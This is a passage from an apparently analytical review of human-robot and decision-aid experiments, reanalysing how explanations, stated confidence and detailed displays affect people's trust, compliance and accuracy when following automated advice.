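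The HRI paper also does not mention the two rounds. It reports that participants were randomly assigned to six robots, and that the groups without explanations were larger because the researchers recruited extra people after a server failure and then recovered the lost data. Someone who read only that paper would think the comparison was fully randomised. If the AAMAS account is right, participants were randomly assigned only within each round, and the main comparisons, between no explanation and either three-sensor reports or confidence statements, are between people recruited at different times. The later participants may have been better at the task, or the researchers may have changed something else in the software.

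The teams with the perfect robot provide a rough check, because their robot made no mistakes for an explanation to reveal. If the second round was easier, or its participants more skilled, these teams should also have done better in that round, but their share of correct decisions did not rise. It was 93% without explanations and about 95% with two-sensor reports in the first round, and 93% and 88% in the second. The AAMAS paper does not list the perfect robot's two-sensor group separately, so the 95% figure is inferred from its averages. Reported trust did not generally rise between the rounds either.

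The results for mission success are more doubtful. With the perfect robot, the success rate was 77% and about 76% in the first round, then 92% and 95% in the second, even though people made no more correct decisions. The explanations may have led people to make fewer fatal mistakes and more that only lost time. The missions, or the way the software scored them, may also have changed between rounds. If such a change added 17 points to every team's success rate, the gain from confidence statements with the faulty robot would be about 28 points instead of 45, which is still a large effect. In the HRI paper's analysis, explanations raised mission success significantly more with the faulty robot than with the perfect one, so a uniform difference between the rounds cannot account for the whole gain.

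The scoring may also have changed between publications. In 2015, Wang and colleagues reported an average of 2.6 successful missions out of 3 with the perfect robot and 1.7 with the faulty one. The 2016 averages imply about 2.3 and 1.4 for what appear to be the same people. Trust ratings are also about 0.3 points higher in the 2015 report. The researchers do not explain these differences. The gain from the later explanations would be smaller using the 2015 figures, because the first-round teams did somewhat better.

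The 2018 follow-up provides the best evidence that the benefit of confidence statements did not come from recruiting people in two rounds. Wang and colleagues had 61 students at a US military college each work with eight robots, in an order that varied from person to person. Half of the robots stated their confidence and half explained nothing. With confidence statements, correct decisions rose from 69% to 85% and reported trust from 2.99 to 5.07. Since each person worked with both kinds of robot, differences between groups cannot explain the result. The follow-up did not include three-sensor reports, but in 2016 these had done about as well as confidence statements among people recruited in the same round.

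### Missing participants and self-ratings

The researchers excluded 18 people who had skipped questions or left the simulation, and noted that all of them had been in groups that received explanations. The group sizes, compared with the numbers assigned, suggest that all the exclusions were in the second round. If people gave up because the explanations confused them, the results from those who remained would make the explanations look better than they were.

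With the faulty robot, however, too few people were missing from the analysis to account for the results. The analysis kept 21 of the 25 people who received three-sensor reports and 23 of the 25 who received confidence statements. If everyone missing had failed all three missions and given the robot the lowest possible trust rating, mission success would have been about 79% with three-sensor reports and 89% with confidence statements, and average trust would have been about 5.3 and 5.7, respectively. These figures are still all well above those for the robot that gave no explanation.

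Gurney and colleagues found complete trust ratings from only 78 of 199 participants, and the structure of their statistical model implies that all 78 were in the three-sensor and confidence groups. Six of the 13 statements about ability were about whether particular sensors were accurate or deserved confidence, so people in the first round may have answered a shorter questionnaire.

The 2016 analysis included trust scores for nearly everyone, so it must have used either the statements that participants in both rounds had rated or an average of whatever each person had rated. If it used the average, the later groups' scores would include ratings of the chemical sensor and the microphone, which worked perfectly, and these could have raised trust scores for the faulty robot. It is unclear from the 2016 papers which method the researchers used. The follow-up makes it unlikely that the questionnaire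 caused the whole rise in trust, but the size of the 2016 rise, from 4.31 to 6.15, is less certain than those figures suggest.

Perceived understanding is even harder to interpret. When both robots gave only recommendations, without explanations, people rated their understanding of the perfect robot at 5.82 on average and of the faulty one at 3.66. People seem to have felt that they understood a robot when it worked. When the faulty robot gave confidence statements, people rated their understanding of it at 5.51, even though a percentage doesn't show how the robot reached its decision. Wang and colleagues called this concerning. In the 2018 follow-up, confidence statements raised perceived understanding from 2.75 to 3.65, while people became worse at naming the robot's faulty parts.

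Perceived understanding and trust were also strongly correlated (0.71) in 2016. The researchers had expected explanations to increase understanding, and understanding to increase trust. The correlation fits that expectation, but it would also appear if success with the robot raised both ratings.

Wang and colleagues built mistakes into the simulation partly to study how explanations could establish or re-establish trust. But participants rated the robot only at the end of each mission, and the 2016 papers report averages of those ratings. The averages show that people who received useful explanations trusted the faulty robot more, but not whether their trust fell after a mistake and then recovered.

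In the 2017 analysis, Wang and colleagues looked at each mission separately but combined the four explanation groups. They found that trust was highest among people who had rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. These people had avoided the harm from the robot's mistake, so their high ratings are not evidence that an explanation repaired damaged trust.

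## How people decide which recommendations to follow

A person can reject the robot's mistakes and still follow its correct recommendations only if they have some way to tell the two apart before entering the building. They also need to know how much risk justifies putting on the protective gear. That is easier to judge in the 2018 follow-up with military cadets, because gear and injuries each add a fixed number of seconds.

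### When to override a "safe" call

In Wang and colleagues' 2018 task, protective gear added 40 seconds and an injury added 180, so wearing the gear saved time on average when the chance of danger exceeded about 22%. A person should therefore override any "safe" call made with less than about 78% confidence. If the robot calls a building safe with 97% confidence, the chance of danger is 3%, and going in unprotected adds about 5 seconds on average. At 63% confidence, it adds about 67 seconds.

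The 78% cut-off applies only when the robot calls a building safe. If the robot is 86% confident that a building is dangerous, a person who goes in unprotected loses about 155 seconds on average. Even a warning at 55% confidence justifies the gear, because the chance of danger is still far above 22%.

When the robot gave no confidence statements, following a "safe" call took almost as much time on average as ignoring it. Each town had four dangerous buildings, and the robot called three of them safe, along with the 11 that were. A "safe" call therefore had a 3 in 14 chance of being wrong, or about 21%. Ignoring the call and wearing the gear added 40 seconds, while following it added about 39 on average.

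The 22% threshold minimises the average time lost, but the cadets also had to enter all 15 buildings within ten minutes. Near the end of a mission, the chance of finishing matters more than the average. Suppose one building is left and any time lost there counts against the limit. With 100 seconds left, wearing the gear guarantees success, so a cadet should wear it even if the chance of danger is only 10%. If only 30 seconds are left, the cadet has no time for the gear and can succeed only by going in unprotected, however high the chance of danger.

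The confidence statements were useful only because the robot did not apply this threshold itself. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes the robots as basing their recommendations on the time lost and the deaths incurred. But this robot said "safe" when it put the chance of danger at 37%, and a robot that weighed time and deaths as the mission did would have recommended the gear.

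If a robot did use the mission's costs, and its probabilities were correct, the chance of danger would be below 22% for every "safe" call and above 22% for every warning. Leaving the time limit aside, a person with the same costs should then follow every recommendation, whether the robot was 80% or 99% confident. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* notes that an explanation cannot change a perfectly rational person's choice if it is derived only from information that person already has. The cadets did not have all the robot's information, because it had reduced its probability to "safe" or "dangerous". They could learn from the confidence figure how close the decision had been.

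### What the cadets did

The 61 cadets, from the US Army's academy at West Point, all searched the same eight towns in the same order, with a different robot in each. Every robot assessed 12 of the 15 buildings in its town correctly. Half of the robots gave the confidence statements. The researchers also varied whether the robot looked like a dog and whether it promised to improve after a mistake, but neither significantly affected compliance or correct decisions.

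When the robot gave confidence statements, the cadets' compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%, even though they reported trusting it more. Their correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. The changes in compliance and correct decisions were both statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

Pynadath and colleagues examined the cadets' decisions building by building and found four common patterns. The first three columns of figures below apply each pattern to the one town for which they list the robot's confidence. The last two show how many missions across all eight towns came closest to each pattern.

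| Pattern | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Time lost to gear and injuries | Missions without explanations | Missions with confidence statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 580 seconds | 160 | 10 |
| Never wear the gear | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 720 seconds | 76 | 34 |
| Wear the gear only where there is danger | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 160 seconds | 9 | 146 |
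| Follow only when confidence is above 90% | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 300 seconds | 1 | 58 |

Without explanations, nearly all the missions came closest to one of the first two patterns, which don't require cadets to judge individual buildings. No cadet in this condition made every decision correctly, and Pynadath and colleagues attribute the nine missions that came close to luck. With confidence statements, cadets made every decision correctly in 108 of 248 missions.

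Cadets with the fourth pattern used the confidence statements but misapplied them. Pynadath and colleagues describe these cadets' threshold for trusting the robot as too high. But a 90% cut-off did no harm for "safe" calls in that town, because the robot was at least 96% confident whenever it correctly called a building safe. The cadets went wrong by applying the same cut-off to the robot's one warning, going in without the gear when it was 86% confident that the building was dangerous. They seem to have treated confidence below the cut-off as a reason to do the opposite of what the robot advised, even when it advised caution.

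The confidence values also made the task fairly easy. In that town, any cut-off between 63% and 86% led to the right decision at every door. If the robot had sometimes been 90% confident in a mistake and 70% confident in a correct call, no cut-off would have ruled out every mistake without also ruling out good advice. The results are good evidence that people can use confidence values that cleanly separate right recommendations from wrong ones, but they don't show how people would cope with values that separate them less cleanly.

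The cadets needed practice even when the robot stated its confidence. Of the about 30 people per mission who had such a robot, nine made every decision correctly in the first mission, compared with 16 to 19 in each of the last four. Eleven cadets made every decision correctly in all four of their missions with confidence statements, while 14 never had a flawless mission. Three of those 14 never wore the gear. Pynadath and colleagues suspect that these three minded the real wait for the gear more than the simulated penalty for dying.

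Gurney and colleagues looked for early signs of how readily a person would follow the robot. Cadets who followed the very first recommendation complied about 4 percentage points more often afterward, but a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust others did not predict compliance. In a later experiment with 148 online workers, people who followed the robot right after its first mistake complied about 19 percentage points more often afterward. These early choices predict how often a person will follow advice, but not how well they will judge which advice to follow.

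### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Wang and colleagues did not report how often the cadets followed right and wrong recommendations separately, but these rates can be worked out from the averages. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same accounting as the earlier equations for compliance and correct decisions. With the robot's ability *a* known, solving those two equations for *r* and *w*, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow, gives

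*r* = (compliance + correct decisions − (1 − *a*)) ÷ 2*a*

*w* = ½ + (compliance − correct decisions) ÷ 2(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is 0.8, so in a town of 15 buildings the robot is right about 12 and wrong about three. Without explanations, the cadets followed about 86% of the right advice and nearly all of the wrong advice. With confidence statements, they followed about 90% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice, so they accepted about one of the three mistakes per town instead of nearly all of them. Rejecting more mistakes accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in correct decisions.

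These reconstructed rates assume that a "correct" decision means using gear in a dangerous building and not using it in a harmless one. Wang and colleagues define correct decisions only by an example, "ending in safety", which could include any decision that avoids injury. However, they must have counted at least some needless gear as a mistake, because 11 of the 15 buildings were harmless. If every decision that avoided injury were correct, nobody could score below 73%, and an average of 69% would be impossible.

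The figure for wrong advice without explanations is less exact than the others. The formula gives an impossible 100.75%, which could be due to rounding. If the true average were 69.4% correct decisions, the result would be 99.75%. The nine near-flawless missions also mean that cadets without explanations rejected a few wrong recommendations, so "nearly all" is the most precise estimate the evidence allows.

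### Why a matching compliance rate does not prove calibration

Wang and colleagues concluded that confidence statements helped the cadets calibrate their trust. They cited the rise in correct decisions and the compliance rate of 78.9%, which was close to the robot's 80% accuracy. The rise in correct decisions supports their conclusion, but the similarity between compliance and accuracy adds little. Cadets who followed a random 80% of the recommendations would also match the robot's accuracy, but only 68% of their decisions would be correct.

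A compliance rate is least informative when it equals the AI's accuracy, because that is when the range of possible results is widest. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of the recommendations from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. They make every decision correctly if they override only the AI's mistakes, but just a third of them correctly if they override only its good advice.

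The same reasoning gives the possible range for the cadets.

| Correct decisions | No explanation (89.3% compliance) | Confidence statement (78.9% compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| If they overrode only good advice | 69.3% | 58.9% |
| If they overrode at random | 73.6% | 67.3% |
| What they achieved | 69% | 85.1% |
| If they overrode mistakes first | 90.7% | 98.9% |

Without explanations, the cadets did about as badly as anyone could at that compliance rate, and they would have gained 11 points by following every recommendation. They did worse than chance, which is odd because they had no way to tell a right "safe" call from a wrong one. Part of the reason is that some cadets never wore the gear, so the only advice they rejected was a correct warning. Others may have put on the gear just after an injury, when the next building was usually safe.

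With confidence statements, the cadets did far better than chance but well short of the best possible result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes the loss caused by following too much or too little advice from the loss caused by choosing the wrong advice to follow. The paper considers only cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the AI's, but its distinction can be applied more loosely here. The cadets fell 14.9 points short of making every decision correctly. They lost 1.1 of those points by following slightly too little advice and the other 13.8 by following the wrong advice. Getting them to follow exactly 80% of the recommendations would therefore have helped very little unless they also became better at choosing which ones to follow.

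People can have a high compliance rate even if they ignore the robot. One cadet never wore the gear, whatever the robot recommended, and still had a compliance rate of 93% because that choice matched 14 of the 15 recommendations.

### Why compliance rose in one study and fell in the other

In the 2016 experiment with online workers, compliance instead rose from 74.2% to 84.6% when the faulty robot stated its confidence, but the change was not statistically significant. Correct decisions rose in both studies. The same two equations, with an error rate of 16.7% for the 2016 robot, show what the studies had in common.

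| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, no explanation | 78% | 57% |
| 2016, confidence statement | 96% | 28% |
| 2018, no explanation | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 2018, confidence statement | 90% | 35% |

In both studies, people who saw confidence statements followed more of the robot's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. Whether overall compliance rises or falls depends on the size of each change and how often the robot is right. In the 2016 study, people without explanations rejected more than a fifth of the correct advice. With confidence statements, people accepted more of it, which raised compliance by about 15 points, and rejected more of the wrong advice, which lowered compliance by about 5. The cadets in the other study already followed most of the correct advice, so accepting more of it added only about 3 points, while rejecting more of the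 wrong advice took away about 13. Overall compliance therefore rose by 10 points in the 2016 study and fell by 10 among the cadets, although people judged the advice better in both studies.

The 2016 rates are rougher estimates than the cadets' rates. Participants who died in the simulation had to search the town again, so the share of their decisions that came with wrong advice may have differed from 16.7%. Using 20% instead changes each of the 2016 rates by less than 4 percentage points.

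The repeated searches may also explain why people in 2016 caught over 40% of the robot's mistakes without any explanation. Someone who had died in a building would know to wear the gear there the next time. The penalty for dying was also heavier than in the later study. Death wiped out all progress in the town, so people had more to lose with every building they searched, and a smaller chance of danger was enough to justify spending a minute on the gear. This could have made people more cautious about every building, including the safe ones. The two studies also differed in their participants and the length of their missions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the penalty for dying.

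Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two explanations can improve accuracy equally even though one makes people override the AI more and the other less. Researchers would miss this difference if they looked only at correct decisions in the 2016 and 2018 studies. If they looked only at compliance, they could conclude that confidence statements made people rely on the robot too much in 2016, or discouraged the cadets from following good advice.

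## Reasons, confidence statements and self-assessments compared

With the faulty scout robot, confidence statements improved people's decisions about as much as reports from three sensors did. In experiments with other decision aids, people have benefited from seeing an aid's reasoning but not its confidence. Those aids' confidence was a less reliable sign of correct advice than the robot's, and their users had no easy precaution like the protective gear.

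### Showing the reasoning

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested reasons and confidence in the same experiment. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. The better choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. These factors had different weights, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's scores. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

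In half the missions, students saw a basic display showing only how the Recommender weighted the three factors. In the other half, they saw a detailed display with the scores it had calculated, the conditions it had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Whenever the Recommender was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the display with the map. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the correct recommendations, so that students could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they spotted an error.

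In addition, 67 of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The other 64 students saw no confidence statement.

| Display | Confidence statement | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Basic | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
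| Detailed | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Detailed | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. If *r* and *w* are again the shares of right and wrong advice that a person follows,

*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often scores 0, and one who follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice scores about 2. The detailed display raised average sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15. This was a large effect by the usual standards (partial eta squared 0.16, where 0.14 counts as large). Confidence statements had no effect, with averages of 1.98 with them and 1.99 without.

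The gain from the detailed display came almost entirely from students accepting more right advice. They did not accept more wrong advice, so the display did more than persuade them. But they still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the display contained the mistakes. In a 2025 analysis of six experiments with this task, Tatasciore and colleagues also found that detailed displays helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice, and made them more inclined to agree with the aid overall.

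The students also did well without the Recommender, choosing correctly about 83% of the time in practice missions. With the Recommender and the basic display, the rates in the table work out to 82% or 83% correct decisions, so the advice added almost nothing to their accuracy. With the detailed display, the figure was about 87%. The students had more practice by the time they used the Recommender, but that was true for both displays, so practice doesn't explain the difference between them.

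### Do the reasons need a recommendation?

An aid could also show its calculations and leave the choice entirely to the person. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students on a similar task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). One group saw no extra information, a second saw the final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

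When students received recommendations, those with extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it (*d* = 0.50, a medium effect). Without recommendations, students with extra information chose correctly 86% of the time, and the information made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that reasons are more useful for checking a proposed answer than for finding one, because the benefit was not significantly larger with recommendations than without them (*p* = 0.28).

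Gegoff and colleagues expected recommendations to make people examine the information less carefully. After each mission, the students with extra information judged whether it had been accurate. They were right 93% of the time with recommendations and 94% without, a statistically significant but very small difference.

Letting people choose when to see detailed information might help them notice mistakes they would otherwise overlook. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned that people pay more attention to information they have asked for, so they let students decide for each mission whether to open the detailed display. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time, students opened it on only 39% and 43% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission looked difficult, but having the choice did not improve their sensitivity. These experiments were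 a poor test of the idea, because the detailed display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall even when it was always shown.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports an attempt to correct people's trust directly. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a more detailed display did.

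### Explaining the rules beforehand

A designer can also explain how an aid works before anyone uses it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tried this in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, where students had to steer a simulated ship to avoid another vessel. The students learned the maritime rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship. Their aid, Caskade, sometimes recommended turning left instead because that was safer or more efficient.

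In the first experiment, the researchers told all 72 students that Caskade took this rule into account, along with safety and efficiency. Caskade gave the right advice in 28 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn, or 87.5%. Students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues. They followed 72% of all its correct turn advice, up from 66%. Pharmer and colleagues concluded that people more readily accept advice that breaks a rule if they know the aid has considered the rule.

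The comparison can't establish this, because every group in the new experiment received the explanation. The aid's algorithm also differed. It did not account for the rule in the earlier experiment, but weighted it equally with safety and efficiency in the new one. Students also now earned points for obeying the rule. Any of these changes could have affected compliance.

Compliance may not have risen, because Pharmer and colleagues give two sets of figures for the earlier experiment, possibly for different sets of trials. The figures in their introduction, 63% for left turns and 71% overall, would leave almost no increase.

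The evidence for greater safety is weaker still. The researchers say in their discussion of the first experiment that safety improved, but in their general discussion they say that ships passed each other at about the same distance as in the earlier study. Students who followed Caskade's correct advice passed much farther from the other ship than those who rejected it (61 pixels against 32, partial eta squared 0.40). This difference shows that the advice was good, but it doesn't show that the explanation made anyone safer.

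The explanation also did not help students spot errors. They followed 72% of the correct turn advice and 68% of the wrong advice, which corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.1. An explanation given once, before the task, is the same for every recommendation. It may make surprising advice easier to accept, but it does little to help a person identify the four scenarios in which the aid is wrong.

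### Confidence that follows difficulty

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed confidence ratings to half of 56 new students. They also made the aid less reliable, so that only 24 of its 32 turn recommendations (75%) were correct. Both its confidence and its errors depended on how hard each scenario was. A scenario was hard if turning left and turning right would leave the ships almost equally far apart.

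| Scenarios | Stated confidence | Advice that was right | Advice followed (both groups together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) | 64% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) | 73% |
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) | 81% |

The ratings brought no benefit. Students who saw them followed 76% of the right advice, against 75% in the other group (*d* = 0.15), and 61% of the wrong advice, against 51% (*d* = 0.29). Neither difference was significant, and safety and reported trust did not differ significantly either. With 56 people and eight wrong recommendations each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on misuse. In the researchers' Bayesian test, the results for wrong advice were only about twice as likely if the ratings had no effect as if they had one.

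Students may have learned little from the aid's confidence ratings that they didn't already know. They received feedback after every scenario, and Pharmer and colleagues think the students noticed that the aid failed more often when the two turns were hard to tell apart. The ratings also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. Its confidence rose by about 10 percentage points from the hard scenarios to the easy ones, while its accuracy rose by 42.

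### A robot that rates its chances before it starts

The aids described so far applied to single recommendations, but a robot can also estimate in advance how well it will do on a whole task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 online workers to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. The workers could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, switching between the two at any time, or they could abort the mission.

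To produce an informed self-assessment, the software simulated the trip 100 times. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a crater and one for every move. The software weighed the runs that ended above zero against those that ended below it, then reported the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". Some participants received these informed reports, while others received reports chosen at random. Everyone also completed some tasks without reports. Separately, the researchers assigned people either a robot that drove well or one that made half of its moves at random.

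Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none (Cramér's *V* = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1), though participants also aborted more missions. Reported trust did not rise significantly and depended far more on how well the robot drove. Good driving raised trust ratings by about one standard deviation. The statistical tests treated each person's tasks as if they came from different people, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

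Inaccurate self-assessments can also mislead people. Participants took over more of the driving after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after better ones, and Conlon and colleagues observed that they tended to do this whether or not the reports were accurate.

Even the informed reports may have been wrong for the robots that drove badly. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations used the robot's planned route, but a bad driver departed from that route on half of its moves. Its reports would then have reflected the danger of the map but not the robot's faulty driving. The researchers do not report the effect of informed reports separately for good and bad drivers, so the benefit may have come mainly from warnings about difficult maps.

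### Why confidence helped with the scout robot

A confidence statement can improve decisions only if it tends to be lower for wrong advice than for right advice and the person can use that difference. This may explain the conflicting results, depending on where each aid's confidence came from.

The scout robot calculated its confidence from its sensor readings, and the number dropped when a working sensor contradicted the broken camera. Tatasciore and colleagues instead assigned the labels themselves. Of every 100 recommendations, they labelled 50 "somewhat confident" (30 right, 20 wrong) and 50 "highly confident" (45 right, 5 wrong). Within those quotas, they assigned labels to missions at random. Pharmer and colleagues based their ratings on difficulty. The averages below are calculated from these figures, using the midpoint of each range for the ships and, for the scout robot, the values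 from the one town for which they were published.

| Study | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Accuracy of the least confident advice | Cheap precaution available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, scout robot (2018) | 96% | 63% | 0 of 3 right | Yes, protective gear |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, vehicles | 78% | 66% | 60% right | No |
| Pharmer and colleagues, ships | 73% | 69% | 58% right | No |

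All three aids reported lower confidence when they were wrong, but the gap fell from 33 points to 12 and then to 4. The larger obstacle was that students could do little about their doubts, because they had to choose one of two vehicles, or turn left or right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and a person knows nothing except the aid's confidence, they should reject advice only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Advice that is right 58% or 60% of the time is still worth following, so a student who used only the confidence statements should have followed every recommendation, as they should have without the statements.

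The protective gear changes this calculation because it took only about 22% as much time as an injury. Suppose that Tatasciore and colleagues' students had used the same aid but could also take a similar precaution, one that prevented any loss from a mistake but itself caused a loss 22% as large. Without confidence statements, each recommendation has a 25% chance of being wrong, so the best policy is to take the precaution every time, for a total loss equal to 22 mistakes per 100 missions. With the same confidence statements as before, the students would take it only for the 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations, for a loss equal to 11 mistakes, and accept 5 mistakes among the rest. This reduces the total loss from 22 mistakes to 16.

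McGuirl and Sarter found similar results when they gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the aid's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw the confidence display followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which works when such advice is usually wrong but also means rejecting the quarter of it that is right.

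The explanation is incomplete, because the students could also judge the missions for themselves. Suppose a student is right 83% of the time alone, on every kind of mission, and independently of the Recommender. They should follow the Recommender when it is highly confident and rely on their own judgement when it is somewhat confident. They would then be right 90% of the time on half of the missions and 83% on the other half, or 86.5% overall. That is 3.5 points better than without the labels, but the actual gain was less than one point.

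The students responded to the labels. They accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice when it was labelled "highly confident", compared with 87% and 74% when it was labelled "somewhat confident". They were about 88% accurate on the "highly confident" missions, but would have been 90% accurate if they had followed every recommendation. The labels changed how willing the students were to agree, but did not make them better at finding the mistakes. A weak signal and the lack of a precaution therefore explain only part of the result, because the students also made poor use of the information they had.

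Differences between the tasks may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, have helped people who were busy with a second task. Someone with little time to check advice may depend more on the aid's stated confidence. A direct test would vary only the gap in confidence or only the burden of taking a precaution, and no experiment described here did that.

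### What a useful explanation contains, and what it costs

An explanation helps a person tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if it contains something that differs between them. This can be reasoning that the person can check against other evidence, such as a list of conditions to compare with the map. It can also be a confidence value, if it falls low enough on bad advice to justify a different choice. When the only alternative is the opposite choice, the chance of the advice being right usually has to be below 50%. A much smaller drop is enough when an easy precaution or a manual override is available.

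More information does not always slow decisions. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, students made correct decisions in 10.7 seconds with the detailed display and 11.7 seconds with the basic one, and they rated their workload slightly lower with the detailed display (4.2 against 4.5 out of 10). The confidence statements made no difference to average time or workload, but students took longer over "somewhat confident" advice than "highly confident" advice (12.0 seconds against 10.3) and found it more work.

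Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information could slow decisions, depending on the design. Students took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision with no extra information, 19.9 seconds when they saw only the final scores, and 15.7 seconds when they also saw the calculations. The group that saw the calculations also reported less workload than the scores-only group (53 against 59 out of 100). Someone who sees only a score has to redo the calculation to check it, whereas someone who sees the calculation can easily notice a missing symbol. Some of the extra time may also have come from the experiment itself, since only the groups with extra information had to judge its accuracy afterward.

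People also need time to learn how to use a detailed display. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments on choosing a display, students who had the detailed display in their first 50 missions did no better than those who had the basic one. In the last 50 missions, after students had completed 100 missions on top of their initial training, the detailed display improved sensitivity (*d* = 0.60) and sped up correct decisions.

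## Explanations at low and high reliability

The vehicle-selection aids described so far gave the right advice between 75% and 82.5% of the time, and none of those experiments compared a better aid with a worse one. Explanations might matter more with a poor aid, because it makes more mistakes for people to find, or with a good one, because people who expect it to be right might otherwise accept its rare mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested both possibilities by varying the aid's reliability and its display in the same experiment.

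### A vehicle aid at 65% and 90%

The 193 participants, students and other local people, each completed 120 missions with a version of the Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers did not reveal these figures, but described the 65% version as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% version as highly reliable but not perfect.

Half the participants had a medium-transparency display, which showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle and which vehicle it rated better on each factor. The high-transparency display also showed the calculations behind those scores. If the aid overlooked a thunderstorm, people with this display could see that the storm's symbol was missing from the graph, while people with medium transparency saw only a wrong total.

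Gegoff and colleagues counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if its information was accurate and it recommended the right vehicle. Some of its mistakes were too small to change the recommendation, so it recommended the right vehicle on somewhat more than 65% of missions at low reliability and 90% at high reliability. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information was accurate. An acceptance counted as correct only if both answers were right, a stricter standard than following good advice.

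Each column below averages over the other factor.

| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance (strict) | 88% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Time per correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Reported trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 3.14 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 | 68.7 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

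With medium transparency, people were much less likely to accept good advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one (*d* = 1.06). The added detail at high transparency reduced this difference to a small, non-significant one.

The standard was strict, so some of this "disuse" may have come from people who followed the right advice but misjudged the information behind it. Gegoff and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed only the 90 of 120 missions on which the aid behaved identically in both reliability conditions, so the missions themselves do not explain the result.

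The detailed display did not help people reject wrong advice overall. Among people who had it, those with the 90% reliable aid rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the 65% reliable aid rejected 76%. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference, and people with the 90% reliable aid rejected 67%. The extra detail therefore made no measurable difference to how often people rejected the more reliable aid's mistakes.

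The 11-point drop is less certain than the result for good advice. The reported *p*-value of 0.02 appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The 90% aid also gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations, so each person's rejection rate was imprecise. The effect of reliability didn't differ significantly between the two displays (*p* = 0.12), so the experiment doesn't establish that detailed displays make people more complacent about good aids.

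People accept fewer mistakes in total from a more reliable aid, even when they reject a smaller share of its mistakes. If every inaccurate display led to wrong advice, people with the detailed display would accept about 8 mistakes per 100 missions from the 65% reliable aid (24% of 35) and between 3 and 4 from the 90% reliable aid (35% of 10).

### Why people check a reliable aid less

Gegoff and colleagues think that people with the 90% aid examined the detailed display less closely. They draw on models of how supervisors divide their attention, in which people look at information more when it is valuable and easy to get. Suppose that checking a display takes five seconds and always reveals any mistake. If 35 displays in 100 contain a mistake, finding each one takes about 14 seconds on average. If only 10 do, it takes 50 seconds. Checking the better aid less often can therefore be a sensible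 use of time, but someone who doesn't look at the graph won't notice that a thunderstorm symbol is missing.

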